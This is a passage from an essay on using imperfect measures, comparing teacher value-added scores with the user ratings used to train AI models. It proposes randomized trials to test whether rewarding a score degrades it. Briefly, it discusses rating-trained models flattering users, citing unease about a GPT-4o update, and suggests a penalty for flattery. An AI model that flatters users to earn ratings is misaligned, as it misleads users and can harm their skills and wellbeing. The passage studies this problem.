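Despite these problems, schools can still have reason to use test results, and companies to use ratings. Koedel and colleagues point out that value-added is about as stable as the measures used to judge salespeople, securities analysts and baseball players. They also cite several studies that find using value-added improves pupils' achievement, even after allowing for its instability. The alternatives have faults too. Under the older evaluations, principals rated nearly all teachers satisfactory, according to Dee and Wyckoff. A company without user ratings would depend more on its own testers. OpenAI's testers were right to be uneasy about GPT-4o, but the company doesn't say how often testers feel uneasy about an update that turns out to be harmless.

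This is a good argument for using imperfect measures, but it doesn't show how much accuracy they lose once people or models start trying to score well on them. For example, Chetty and colleagues estimate that dismissing teachers based on three years of results would gain $184,000 per classroom, but this assumes the scores would stay as accurate after the dismissals began.

An experiment could show the effect of rewarding a score by randomizing whether the score is used for rewards. A state could randomly choose which districts count value-added in teachers' evaluations, then compare their pupils with those in other districts on a test that affects nobody's pay, and later on graduation. A company could train one version of a model with users' ratings and another without them, randomly assign people to a version, and measure their unaided skill or loneliness months later.

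Suppose the ratings predict that the first version will leave people six points better off than the second. If people actually end up two points better off, the ratings exaggerated the benefit, but the company was right to use them. If people end up two points worse off, the company would have done better without the ratings. A third version, trained on ratings but with a penalty for flattery, would show whether the company can keep the useful part of the ratings and avoid some of the harm.
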